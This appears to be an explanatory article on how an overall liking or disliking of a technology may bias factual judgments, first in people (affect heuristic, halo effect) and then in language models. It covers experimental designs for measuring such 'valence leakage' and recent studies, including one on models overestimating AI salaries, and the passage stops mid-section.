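# How a language model's attitude to a technology can bias its judgment of unrelated facts

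## How liking and disliking shape people's judgments of risk and benefit

People often judge the separate properties of a thing by how much they like the thing as a whole. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may assume, without checking, that nuclear plants are also expensive, slow to build and dirty, even though disliking nuclear power isn't evidence for any of these claims. This person would be roughly right about cost and construction time, since many recent plants in Europe and the United States have cost far more and taken years longer than planned. They would be wrong about carbon emissions, which are low for nuclear power.

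For about a century, psychologists have studied how people's likes and dislikes affect their other judgments, and since the 1970s they have studied this closely in judgments of hazardous technologies. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people ask them about contested technologies, drugs and policies and often act on the answers. Studies of language models can borrow terms and some experimental designs from the human research. Researchers still disagree about whether feeling or ordinary reasoning links people's judgments of risk and benefit.

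Valence is how good or bad something seems overall, before anyone considers its particular properties. Psychologists often call this "affect". *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) uses the word for a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not, and that also marks the thing itself as positive or negative. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by how they feel about it. It is fast because consulting one overall impression takes less effort than recalling examples and weighing pros and cons.

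The halo effect is the broader tendency for an overall impression to influence ratings of separate attributes. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, described raters who thought of a person in general as "rather good or rather inferior" and let that feeling influence their judgment of each quality. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings of physique and at 0.64 with his ratings of character. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested the idea by filming a college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent, in a warm interview and a cold one. Students who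 saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students did not notice this influence, and those who saw the cold interview even believed that his irritating accent had made them dislike him.

### Why risk and benefit should not move in opposite directions

Risk and benefit make a good test case because there is little reason for them to be negatively correlated in the world. A society tends to tolerate a very dangerous activity only if it brings something valuable, so across the activities it allows, risk and benefit should correlate positively, if at all. Yet people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. They see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

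Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that this pattern held under two different measures. They also found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it tended to do the reverse.

The negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit could also arise without any feeling. Perhaps people ignore the exact wording of the scale and report a net figure. Asked how risky X-rays are, they would subtract the benefit from the risk and give the remainder. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments run to decide between the explanations.

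One experiment tested the effect of time pressure on judgments of risk and benefit. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, among them cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. They gave all the ratings on one scale before starting on the other. For 28 of the students, the computer beeped if they hadn't rated an item within 5.2 seconds and kept beeping until they did. The other 26 had no time limit. Consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing up risks and benefits, so time pressure should strengthen the negative correlation between the two ratings if feeling is behind it.

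Time pressure made the correlation between students' ratings of risk and benefit more negative, but the size of the effect depended on how the correlation was calculated. Across the average ratings of the 23 items, the correlation was −0.80 with time pressure and −0.75 without, almost no difference. When Finucane and colleagues calculated it within each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases, it averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was larger when they took one item at a time and correlated the ratings across students. The mean over the items was then −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and +0.07.

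Calculating the correlation for one item at a time is also the most informative method, because a correlation among students' ratings of alcohol must come from differences between the students, not from real differences between alcohol and bicycles. Still, the groups were small, and the clock had a statistically significant effect on the correlation for only five of the 23 items. The students without a clock averaged about 5.5 seconds an item, only about a second more than the hurried group's 4.4. Their correlations were nevertheless weak, which suggests that people can keep risk and benefit fairly separate with very little extra time.

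### Telling people about one property and asking about the other

The other experiment tried to change the overall impression directly. Students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives a sample of 213, but the group sizes add up to 219) rated the risk and the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student read only one of four kinds of text: those describing the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high, or the benefit as low.

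The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record, federal regulators at every plant, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which according to the text harmed no one's health. It contained nothing about how much electricity the plants supply or its cost. After reading it, people lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

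Four kinds of text and three technologies gave twelve such pairs of shifts. Finucane and colleagues divided each average shift by its standard error, then correlated the shifts in the property that the text described with the shifts in the property that it left out. The correlation was −0.75. The tendency was real but much less consistent in individual people than in these averages. The text moved the rating of the property it described in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

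Twelve averages from one group of American students would be weak evidence alone. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 adults, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The correlation over the twelve pairs was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. They also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each person giving several ratings. It too showed that the texts affected ratings of the property they didn't describe, though not for every one of the four kinds of text.

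| What the text conveyed | Property rated | Shift expected from the affect heuristic | Average shift (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology brings little benefit did not come to see it as riskier, even though they rated its benefit considerably lower afterwards. The original data were similar. Only two of the twelve pairs broke the pattern, and both involved low-benefit texts, one on nuclear power and the other on food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues offer several possible reasons. News of a small benefit may be too bland to change how people feel, unlike news of danger. Or people may know, at some level, that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous, and this knowledge may offset the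 effect of the bad impression.

### Feeling or inference?

Neither of the original experiments measured people's feelings. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which their own work shares. They note that the affect heuristic would lead people to change their ratings of risk after news about benefit, or the reverse, but that other mechanisms would too.

The experiment with the texts is weaker evidence against the bookkeeping explanation than it may seem. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that an analytic reader, told only about risk, would leave the benefit rating alone. That is true of a reader who takes "beneficial" to mean useful, harms aside. But participants rated how beneficial nuclear power is "to US society as a whole", and many people would take that to mean whether it does good on balance. For them, news that accidents are rare is a good reason to raise the rating.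 Efendic and colleagues raise a related worry, that many people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" little more than "good", in which case the two scales partly measure the same thing. A shift in the second rating is an error only if the news is no evidence about the property people were asked to rate.

The main evidence that feeling drives these judgments is therefore the time-pressure experiment, the smaller of the two. Evidence from people's moods adds little support. In their American sample, Efendic and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between risk and benefit ratings among people in a pleasant mood, but they had few unhappy participants, and they cite earlier work in which a negative mood strengthened the link. They also cite a study in which changing what people recalled affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did. It seems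 safe to conclude that news about risk changes judgments of benefit and that news of a large benefit lowers judgments of risk, but how much of this is due to feeling remains unsettled.

### Attitudes to AI

Surveys about artificial intelligence show the same negative correlation, but it is easy to read too much into it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) presented 1,100 people in Germany with statements about what AI might do or bring about within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, from negative to positive. Across the 71 statements, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.52. Overall value, which is a measure of valence, correlated at −0.80 with risk and +0.90 with benefit.

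But the statements included "AI destroys humanity" and "AI improves our health". An unbiased person would call the first risky and useless and the second useful and fairly safe, so a list with enough statements like these will yield a negative correlation between risk and usefulness whether or not the raters are biased. Brauner and colleagues found a few exceptions to the pattern. For example, the public saw AI that creates valuable works of art as low in risk but nearly useless.

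Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the same statements to 119 academic AI researchers. Statements rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, and this correlation was almost the same for the researchers (−0.53) as for the public (−0.52). The groups differed when the comparison was between people. Members of the public who gave AI higher risk ratings on average tended to give it lower benefit ratings (−0.64), but this correlation was much weaker among the researchers (−0.30). A researcher's worry about AI therefore only weakly predicts how useful that researcher thinks it is.

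Knowledge may help people judge risk and benefit separately. This would fit the result for alcohol in the time-pressure experiment, where the link across people was also what varied. But the researchers were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and email, and they answered in English while the public answered in German. Brauner and colleagues also caution that quick ratings of one-line scenarios capture gut reactions more than considered views, and that the choice of statements could create a spurious correlation.

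### Terms from machine learning

A language model could show a similar bias without feeling anything, if something inside it marked a subject as good or bad overall and that mark shifted its answers about particular facts. Whether this happens depends on how developers build the model.

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first large stage of training, by predicting the next piece across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, much of it written by people.

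Pretraining produces a program that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. To improve its answers, developers commonly collect preference labels, each of which records which of two answers a rater (a person or another AI system) preferred. They use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer that raters tended to choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

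An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. Developers use AI judges to grade other models' answers in tests, often on several criteria at once, and to supply preference labels when human raters would be too slow or expensive.

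## When a link between two judgments is an error, and how to measure it

Two properties of a technology can be logically independent and still be evidence for each other. A drug's power to shrink tumours and its tendency to harm embryos are logically independent because a drug could have both, either one alone, or neither. Evidential independence is a stronger condition, which holds when learning that a technology has property A leaves the probability of property B unchanged, so that P(B | A) = P(B). Calling a shift in a model's judgment an error requires showing evidential independence, and it is easy to stop after showing logical independence.

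Properties are often evidence for each other because they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, about a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill. They eat at the same restaurants, and one time in ten the food is tainted. Tainted food gives each of them an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% otherwise, and neither makes the other ill. The leading lady's overall chance of being ill is 17%, but it rises to 43% if the leading man is ill.

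Once someone has tested the food, however, learning that the leading man is ill no longer changes the chance that she is. That chance is 80% if the food was tainted and 10% if it wasn't, whether or not he is ill. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. Experiments on language models rely on the same idea. If a prompt already contains the evidence that settles a question, other news about the technology should no longer affect the model's answer.

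A shared source of information can also link judgments about unrelated properties. If a manufacturer's brochure exaggerates how much a pesticide raises crop yields, a sensible reader will trust the brochure's safety figures less too.

Regulation links risk and benefit in the opposite direction to the affect heuristic. Because all drugs can cause harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, as *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains. The agency may accept greater risk when patients have no other treatment. It is likely to accept less in medicines that prevent disease, because the people who take them may be healthy. So someone who knows only that an approved drug can destroy the liver should guess that it treats something serious.

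Selection has the same effect without a regulator, because people abandon technologies that are both dangerous and useless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that inventors produce 400 technologies, 100 for each combination of risky or safe with useful or useless. At this point, risky technologies are as likely to be useful as safe ones. People then abandon 90 of the 100 risky, useless technologies and keep everything else. Among the technologies still in use, 91% of the risky ones are useful, compared with 50% of the safe ones. A model would therefore be reasoning well if it raised its estimate of a common technology's usefulness after learning that the technology is dangerous.

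### Thalidomide

The drug thalidomide has caused grave harm but also has real benefits. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts how the German company Grünenthal began selling it for insomnia in 1957. Rodents tolerated very high doses, and the company proclaimed it completely safe, even for morning sickness in pregnancy. By the time sales ended in 1961, it may have caused birth defects in nearly 10,000 people, about half of whom survived childhood. Doctors now use thalidomide and its derivatives to treat leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *A review of thalidomide and digestive system related diseases* reports that the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for myeloma in 2006.

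Thalidomide's benefit and harm both seem to depend on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. When thalidomide binds to cereblon, cereblon marks proteins that it would otherwise leave alone. In myeloma, destroying two of these proteins helps the patient. In an embryo, destroying another, SALL4, which limbs need to develop, probably causes much of the damage. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* cautions that nobody has shown conclusively that the loss of SALL4 explains all of it.

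The drug is useful against cancer, although someone who knows only its history might assume otherwise. Someone who knows how the drug works would treat a benefit as evidence of a risk. If a new derivative works against myeloma by the same mechanism, that is a reason to suspect that it also harms embryos.

The accuracy of a single answer can't show whether an overall impression influenced it. Grünenthal's claim that thalidomide was safe drew on real evidence from tests in rodents, but it was disastrously wrong. Prejudice can also lead to a true conclusion, as when an opponent of nuclear power assumes that new plants are expensive.

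### What a label tells the reader

An experimenter can test for such an influence by varying a cue, which is a name, label or unrelated piece of information that makes the thing judged seem better or worse. But cues tend to carry more information than the experimenter intends. If the cue is evidence about the fact in question, a change in the judgment is a legitimate inference.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed how much people can infer from one label. They gave 3,080 Americans a short story about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and told some of them that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked about ten features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the simplest version of the story, the label changed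 the average answer about all ten. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to picture it as rich, Christian, white and allied with the United States.

These people were reasoning sensibly, since real democracies are more likely to have these features. Dafoe and colleagues call such a reader a "realistic Bayesian", someone whose starting beliefs match real-world correlations and who updates them by the laws of probability. But if people are less willing to attack the democracy, the experimenter can't tell whether the reason is its form of government or something else the label led them to assume.

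Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to treat the story as general, not about any particular country, made little difference. Adding details about alliances, trade and military strength reduced the shift in beliefs about those matters and closely related ones, but not about religion or wealth. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the country stayed democratic, or died, and the army took over. Readers then had little reason to connect the country's form of government with its religion or wealth, and most of the differences shrank considerably.

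Even when a story says that a lottery decided the outcome, the outcome can change how readers picture the background. In another of their experiments, employees in a story won or lost a lottery for places in their company's nursery. People who read about winning pictured a somewhat different company from people who read about losing, possibly because a win suggests there were plenty of places.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem in a language model. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a shopper and offered it 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to double the normal price. They also asked it to estimate details that an experimental change in price shouldn't affect. As the price rose, so did its estimates of what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many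 days the product had left before it expired. These guesses would be reasonable in a real shop. But the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices, while in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, willingness to buy fell as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The product costs $5" could describe a price that an experimenter picked at random or one that a shop chose for its own reasons, and the two call for different answers. In the notation of causal inference, the experimenter wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when the experimenter sets the price. The model may instead be answering with P(purchase | price), the probability of a purchase when that price is observed.

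To correct this, they stated in the prompt that the price was random and gave its range. This reduced the prediction error of every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Some of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the original prompt told the model to be a customer and the new one told it to be an expert in predicting customers.

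When Gui and Toubia filled in a missing detail, the price of a competing product, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, which real shoppers don't do. In a test of factual judgment, too, stating that the cue was assigned at random is probably better than listing everything it might imply. A prompt about a drug could explain, for example, that a computer picked the drug's name at random from a list.

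### True halo and halo error

Psychologists who study job performance ratings have argued over a similar problem for decades. Suppose a manager gives an employee high marks for punctuality, teamwork and technical skill. The marks may all be high because the manager likes the employee, or because the employee is good at all three. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) uses "true halo" for the actual correlation between the qualities and "halo error" for the effect of the rater's general impression on the separate ratings.

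Ratings don't simply add halo error to true halo, so a researcher can't find the error by subtracting true halo from the halo observed in the ratings. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* describes an experiment in which people rated videotaped performances. Different aspects of performance were more closely correlated in some sets of tapes than in others. This had only a small effect on how closely the ratings were correlated, and only extreme differences between the sets produced a reliable difference in the ratings.

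Several studies found that ratings correlated less than the real qualities did. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* offers a simpler explanation than a reverse halo: raters with an ordinary halo also make mistakes, which can weaken correlations. Suppose two qualities correlate at 0.6, and random error makes up half of the variation in each rating. The ratings would then correlate at only 0.3. Even if a general impression raised this to 0.5, a sizeable bias, the ratings would still correlate less than the qualities.

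Halo can even accompany accuracy. In *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, more closely correlated ratings were more accurate on two measures. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, suggested a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, partly because nobody had separated true halo from illusory halo.

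For language models too, the strength of the correlation between judgments of risk and benefit doesn't show whether those judgments are biased. To find out, an experimenter has to change the model's impression of the technology while keeping the facts the same.

### A definition of valence leakage

Valence leakage is a change in a factual judgment caused by valence, where the valence carries no evidence about that fact. The experimenter chooses a target property, which is the one fact the model has to judge, and fixes the evidence about it. Only the cue varies. The leakage L is then the difference between two expected judgments:

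$$L = E[J \mid \text{good cue}, e] - E[J \mid \text{bad cue}, e]$$

Here J is the model's answer, e is the evidence, and E is the expected value, the average over all the answers the model might give to the same prompt. For a harm, where a lower number is better, the experimenter reverses the sign so that a positive L always means the good cue led to the more favourable judgment.

The formula measures leakage only if the cue is uninformative once the evidence is known. If T is the true value of the target property, this condition is

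$$P(T \mid \text{good cue}, e) = P(T \mid \text{bad cue}, e)$$

In Reichenbach's terms, the evidence must screen off the cue from the target, meaning that the cue adds no information about the target once the evidence is known. Otherwise, the difference mixes leakage with legitimate inference, and the experimenter must work out how far an unbiased judge would have moved and subtract that. Nobody knows this figure for most contested technologies, so it is safer to choose a cue for which it should be zero.

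The formula alone can't show that the cue's valence changed the answer, rather than something else about the cue. The words "nuclear" and "solar" differ in how good they seem, but also in how common they are and in what figures tend to appear near them. An experimenter therefore needs several positive cues and several negative ones that otherwise have little in common, and a separate measure of how favourably the model rates each cue. If valence is responsible, the judgments should vary with those ratings.

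### Correlating errors across many technologies

Researchers can look for leakage with four main designs, the simplest of which needs no cue. The experimenter lists, say, 40 technologies and several properties with known values, such as deaths, cost and carbon emissions. The model estimates each property of each technology in a separate conversation. The experimenter subtracts the known value from each estimate to get an error, then correlates the errors in one property with the errors in another across the 40 technologies. If the model tends to overstate both cost and deaths for the same technologies, the real relation between cost and deaths is probably not the reason, since the subtraction was meant to remove it.

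The subtraction can fail, though, when a model knows little and gives middling estimates for everything. Its estimates are then too high where the true value is low and too low where it is high, so its errors on the two properties are correlated if the true values are. To avoid this, the experimenter can fit a line that predicts the model's estimates from the known values of both properties, and correlate only the parts of the estimates that the line doesn't predict. Residual halo, a measure used for AI judges, rests on similar reasoning.

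With 40 technologies, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty. A weaker link could easily be missed. Testing many pairs of properties also creates false positives. Ten properties make 45 pairs, and about two of these would pass the threshold by chance even if the model had no bias.

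This design covers real technologies and ordinary questions, but it can't identify why errors occur together. A model that learned about solar panels mainly from old texts would overstate their cost and understate their efficiency, so it would look biased against solar power when it was only out of date. The reference values may also share a bias if they come from one partisan report. Correlated errors are a good reason to run an experiment with a cue, but they are weak evidence of leakage.

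### Swapping the name

A label swap changes only the name of the thing judged, not the evidence about it. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used this design on a very large scale. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a gap for the name of a politician, country or company. Each sentence contains enough information to determine the correct answer. One describes a policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, so the correct label is "not credible" whether the gap contains Sweden or Algeria.

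To score a name in a sentence, they gave each possible label k a weight w, with higher weights for more favourable labels. They multiplied each weight by the probability that the model assigned to that label, and added up the results:

$$s = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{label } k \mid \text{sentence with the name})$$

Some sentences describe worse conduct than others, so raw scores aren't comparable across sentences. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore converted each name's score s to (s − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all the names in the same sentence. A name's bias score is the average of this figure over all the sentences for a task. A positive score means the name gets better labels, on average, than other names in identical text.

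Sentences written by a model might give different results from real ones. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues also put the names into real news, tweets and financial texts, after masking the original names and rewriting details that could reveal them. For one large model, Llama 3 70B, the scores from the real and model-written English sentences had correlations of 0.88 to 0.95.

The main strength of a label swap is that any consistent difference must come from the name. But this scoring method compares each name with the average name, so a high score could reflect either favouritism towards that name or prejudice against the others. A swap also depends on the text settling the question. In an experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, people read about a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya, and drew different conclusions about the applicant's background depending on the name. When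 the story also included an assessment of the applicant as a worker, most of these differences shrank, but people still made different guesses about how poor the applicant's family had been and whether the applicant would soon have another child.

Swapping "nuclear plant" for "wind farm" would be worse, since a model has a lot of relevant information about both. It is safer to use two names for the same thing, such as a drug's brand name and its chemical name, or to give the model a text that states the figure in question. But a model that copies that figure will show no leakage, even if its estimates would shift when the evidence left more room for judgment.

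### Describing one property and asking about another

Finucane and colleagues used this design when they told people about a technology's risk and asked about its benefit. With a model, the experimenter gives a favourable text about one property in some conversations and an unfavourable one in others, then asks about the target property. People who rate a technology before and after reading remember their first rating. The experimenter can avoid this problem with a model by starting a fresh conversation each time, without the earlier answers.

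The design resembles ordinary use, in which someone might paste in an article about accidents at a power plant and then ask what its electricity costs. But legitimate inference is hard to rule out, because the text contains real news about the technology. In Efendic and colleagues' data from people, the shift in the rating of the property the text described statistically accounted for part of the shift in the other rating. This result is equally consistent with people reasoning from one property to the other and with a change in their overall impression of the technology.

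The direction of the shift can help distinguish an error from a reasonable inference. Where selection or regulation links risk and benefit, news of danger should raise a model's estimate of usefulness, while the affect heuristic predicts that it will lower it. If the estimate falls, selection can't be the explanation, though some other inference might be. It also helps to ask a narrow question, because "How many kilowatt-hours does this power plant generate in a year?" leaves much less room for a general verdict than "How beneficial is it?"

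### Inventing the technology

A model has learned from so much text about nuclear power that its answers may just repeat what people have written. It cannot have memorised facts about an invented technology, so the experimenter makes up a product, checks that nothing with the same name exists, writes the evidence about the target property, and adds a favourable or unfavourable cue.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, took this approach to an extreme by giving some of its variables random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" as names. The tasks came from an earlier experiment with 48 undergraduates. Each describes two independent causes that can produce the same effect and gives the state of some of the variables. The model then estimates the probability of another variable on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the strings are meaningless, the model can't rely on facts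 about the things they name.

When a test involves two causes and one effect, correct reasoning can also look like an error. Independent causes stop being independent once someone knows that their shared effect has occurred. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is dead or its tank is empty. If it has failed to start and the tank turns out to be empty, a dead battery becomes less likely. Similarly, low risk and high benefit both make regulatory approval of a drug more likely. If a prompt states that an invented drug's risk and benefit are independent, and then mentions that regulators have approved it, a model would be right to treat high risk as a sign of high benefit.

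Invented names don't remove general knowledge, because a word like "preservative" still evokes what the model has learned about preservatives. Random strings remove most of that knowledge, but also most of what could make a thing seem good or bad, so the cue has to supply all of the valence. Results from invented products also may not apply to vaccines or nuclear power. A model has stronger associations with those, which could increase leakage, and has learned more facts about them, which could reduce it.

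### A worked example

In an imaginary experiment with made-up numbers, a prompt describes an invented food preservative. Three small trials of equal size found 1, 3 and 8 allergic reactions per 1,000 people. In half of the conversations, the prompt adds that the preservative keeps bread fresh for 12 days, and in the other half it gives 4 days. The model estimates how many people in 1,000 would have an allergic reaction.

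| Cue | Number of answers | Mean estimate (reactions per 1,000) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps bread fresh for 12 days | 50 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Keeps bread fresh for 4 days | 50 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The difference is 4.3 − 3.1 = 1.2 reactions per 1,000, in favour of the preservative with the good cue. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary if the experimenter collected new answers, is

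$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6^2}{50} + \frac{1.6^2}{50}} = 0.32$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference, from about 0.6 to about 1.8. It excludes zero, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the difference. Smaller leaks take many more answers to measure. A difference of 0.3 would require 800 answers per condition for the same relative precision.

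A careful reader could defend either average, 3.1 or 4.3, because the three trials average 4 reactions per 1,000 and their middle result is 3. The difference between the two averages is a problem only if shelf life is no evidence about allergies.

How long a preservative works could be evidence about how many reactions it causes, because one that works for 12 days might be a stronger chemical. But that would raise the model's estimate in the 12-day condition, where the estimate was lower. Anchoring, a pull towards nearby numbers, should also raise it, because 12 is larger than 4. Both effects would therefore hide some of the leakage.

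A harder objection to answer is that a preservative that lasts only 4 days might come from a careless manufacturer, whose products contain more impurities. The prompt could block this inference by stating that a computer chose the shelf life at random. But that would also reveal that the question is part of an experiment, which might change the model's answer, so it would be sensible to run the test both with and without the statement.

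To find out which of the two cues is responsible, a third set of conversations could replace the shelf life in the prompt with something neutral, such as the colour of the packaging. If the average estimate there were 4.2, almost all of the difference would come from the good cue lowering the estimate rather than the bad cue raising it.

The experimenter should also ask each question in a separate session. If the model has just called the preservative excellent, it may make its next answer consistent with that praise. Similarly, *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, advises supervisors that they can reduce halo errors by rating different traits at separate times.

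A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the experimenter needs many answers per condition. But even thousands of answers to one prompt are evidence about that prompt only. The result might depend on the word "fresh" or the order of the sentences. Paraphrases of the prompt would test this, and 20 or 30 other invented products would show whether the leakage extends beyond one preservative. The experimenter should then calculate one difference per product and base the interval on how much these differences vary, because treating every answer as independent evidence would make the interval far too narrow.

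Finally, the experiment needs a positive control, a cue that ought to change the answer. The prompt could mention that the preservative contains peanut protein, or add a much larger trial with 8 reactions per 1,000. If the estimate doesn't rise, the model may be ignoring everything after the first three trials, or may have learned to disregard every cue. Such a model would show no leakage from the shelf life but would still judge allergic reactions poorly, so a finding of no leakage would mean little.

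## Experiments that keep the evidence fixed and change the name or the stakes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Finucane and colleagues' experiment on current language models, in which models are told about a technology's risk and researchers measure how far their estimates of its benefit then move, or the reverse. Researchers have collected risk and benefit ratings from models without trying to change them, and have run experiments that change something else, such as a job title or what will happen if the model gives a high estimate.

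### Ratings of risk and benefit

For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers surveyed about 2,000 Americans and then gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each person's answers to most of the questions. The model had to predict that person's other answers, including ratings of the risks and benefits of bicycles, alcohol, chemical plants and pesticides. In the respondents' own ratings, risk and benefit had a statistically significant negative correlation for three of the four items. The model's predictions also produced negative correlations, but only one was significant.

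Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the same tasks to other models. The correlation was positive with Qwen 2.5 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A model that imitates a biased person well should reproduce the bias, so a weak correlation may only mean that the imitation is poor. The correlation therefore doesn't show that these models separate risk from benefit better than people do. To learn how the model itself judges, researchers would have to vary what it reads and question it without assigning it a persona.

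In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four older experiments on American political opinion with language models. Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. One of the experiments measured support for fracking and carbon nanotubes. In the original, scientific information could raise people's support, and politicised information could lower it.

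Pate and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and questions that people had been given. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to check whether the models' average answers rose and fell across the experimental conditions as people's had. Only four models answered often enough to be included for fracking and nanotubes. Their correlations with the human results ranged from −0.02 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. Correlations in the other three experiments were mostly weak too, and Pate and colleagues conclude that the models don't show human-like motivated reasoning.

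This is weak evidence against valence leakage. The experiments measured the models' stated support for a policy or technology, which isn't a factual judgment. Several also relied on party loyalty, and a model with no assigned identity has no party. Such a model could fail to match the human pattern and still have a bias of its own. Refusals make the results even harder to interpret, because several models' refusal rates depended on which text they were given.

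### A job title and a salary estimate

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models overrate AI. They used 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its minimum where the settings allowed it.

Trabelsi and colleagues first asked the models open questions about what to study, where to invest, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. They don't call this bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list.

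Trabelsi and colleagues tested salary estimates, which can be checked against recorded pay. From records that US employers file with the Department of Labor, they matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. On average, the 11 models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.0% and those of the other jobs by 3.5%. Every model overestimated the AI salaries by more, with a gap of between 4.6 and 18.9 percentage points after adjustment for the matching.

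The AI jobs might still have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. So Trabelsi and colleagues took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, and presented each set of job details under both titles, keeping the occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions the same. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%.

Part of that rise is a legitimate inference. The AI jobs in these pairs really did pay 2.66% more than their matches, so a title that mentions AI is evidence of somewhat higher pay. If a model predicts $100,000 under the ordinary title, it should predict about $102,660 under the AI title. The average response to the new title would instead take it to $110,170. Only the excess over the justified figure can count as bias:

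$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} - 1 \approx 7.32\%$$

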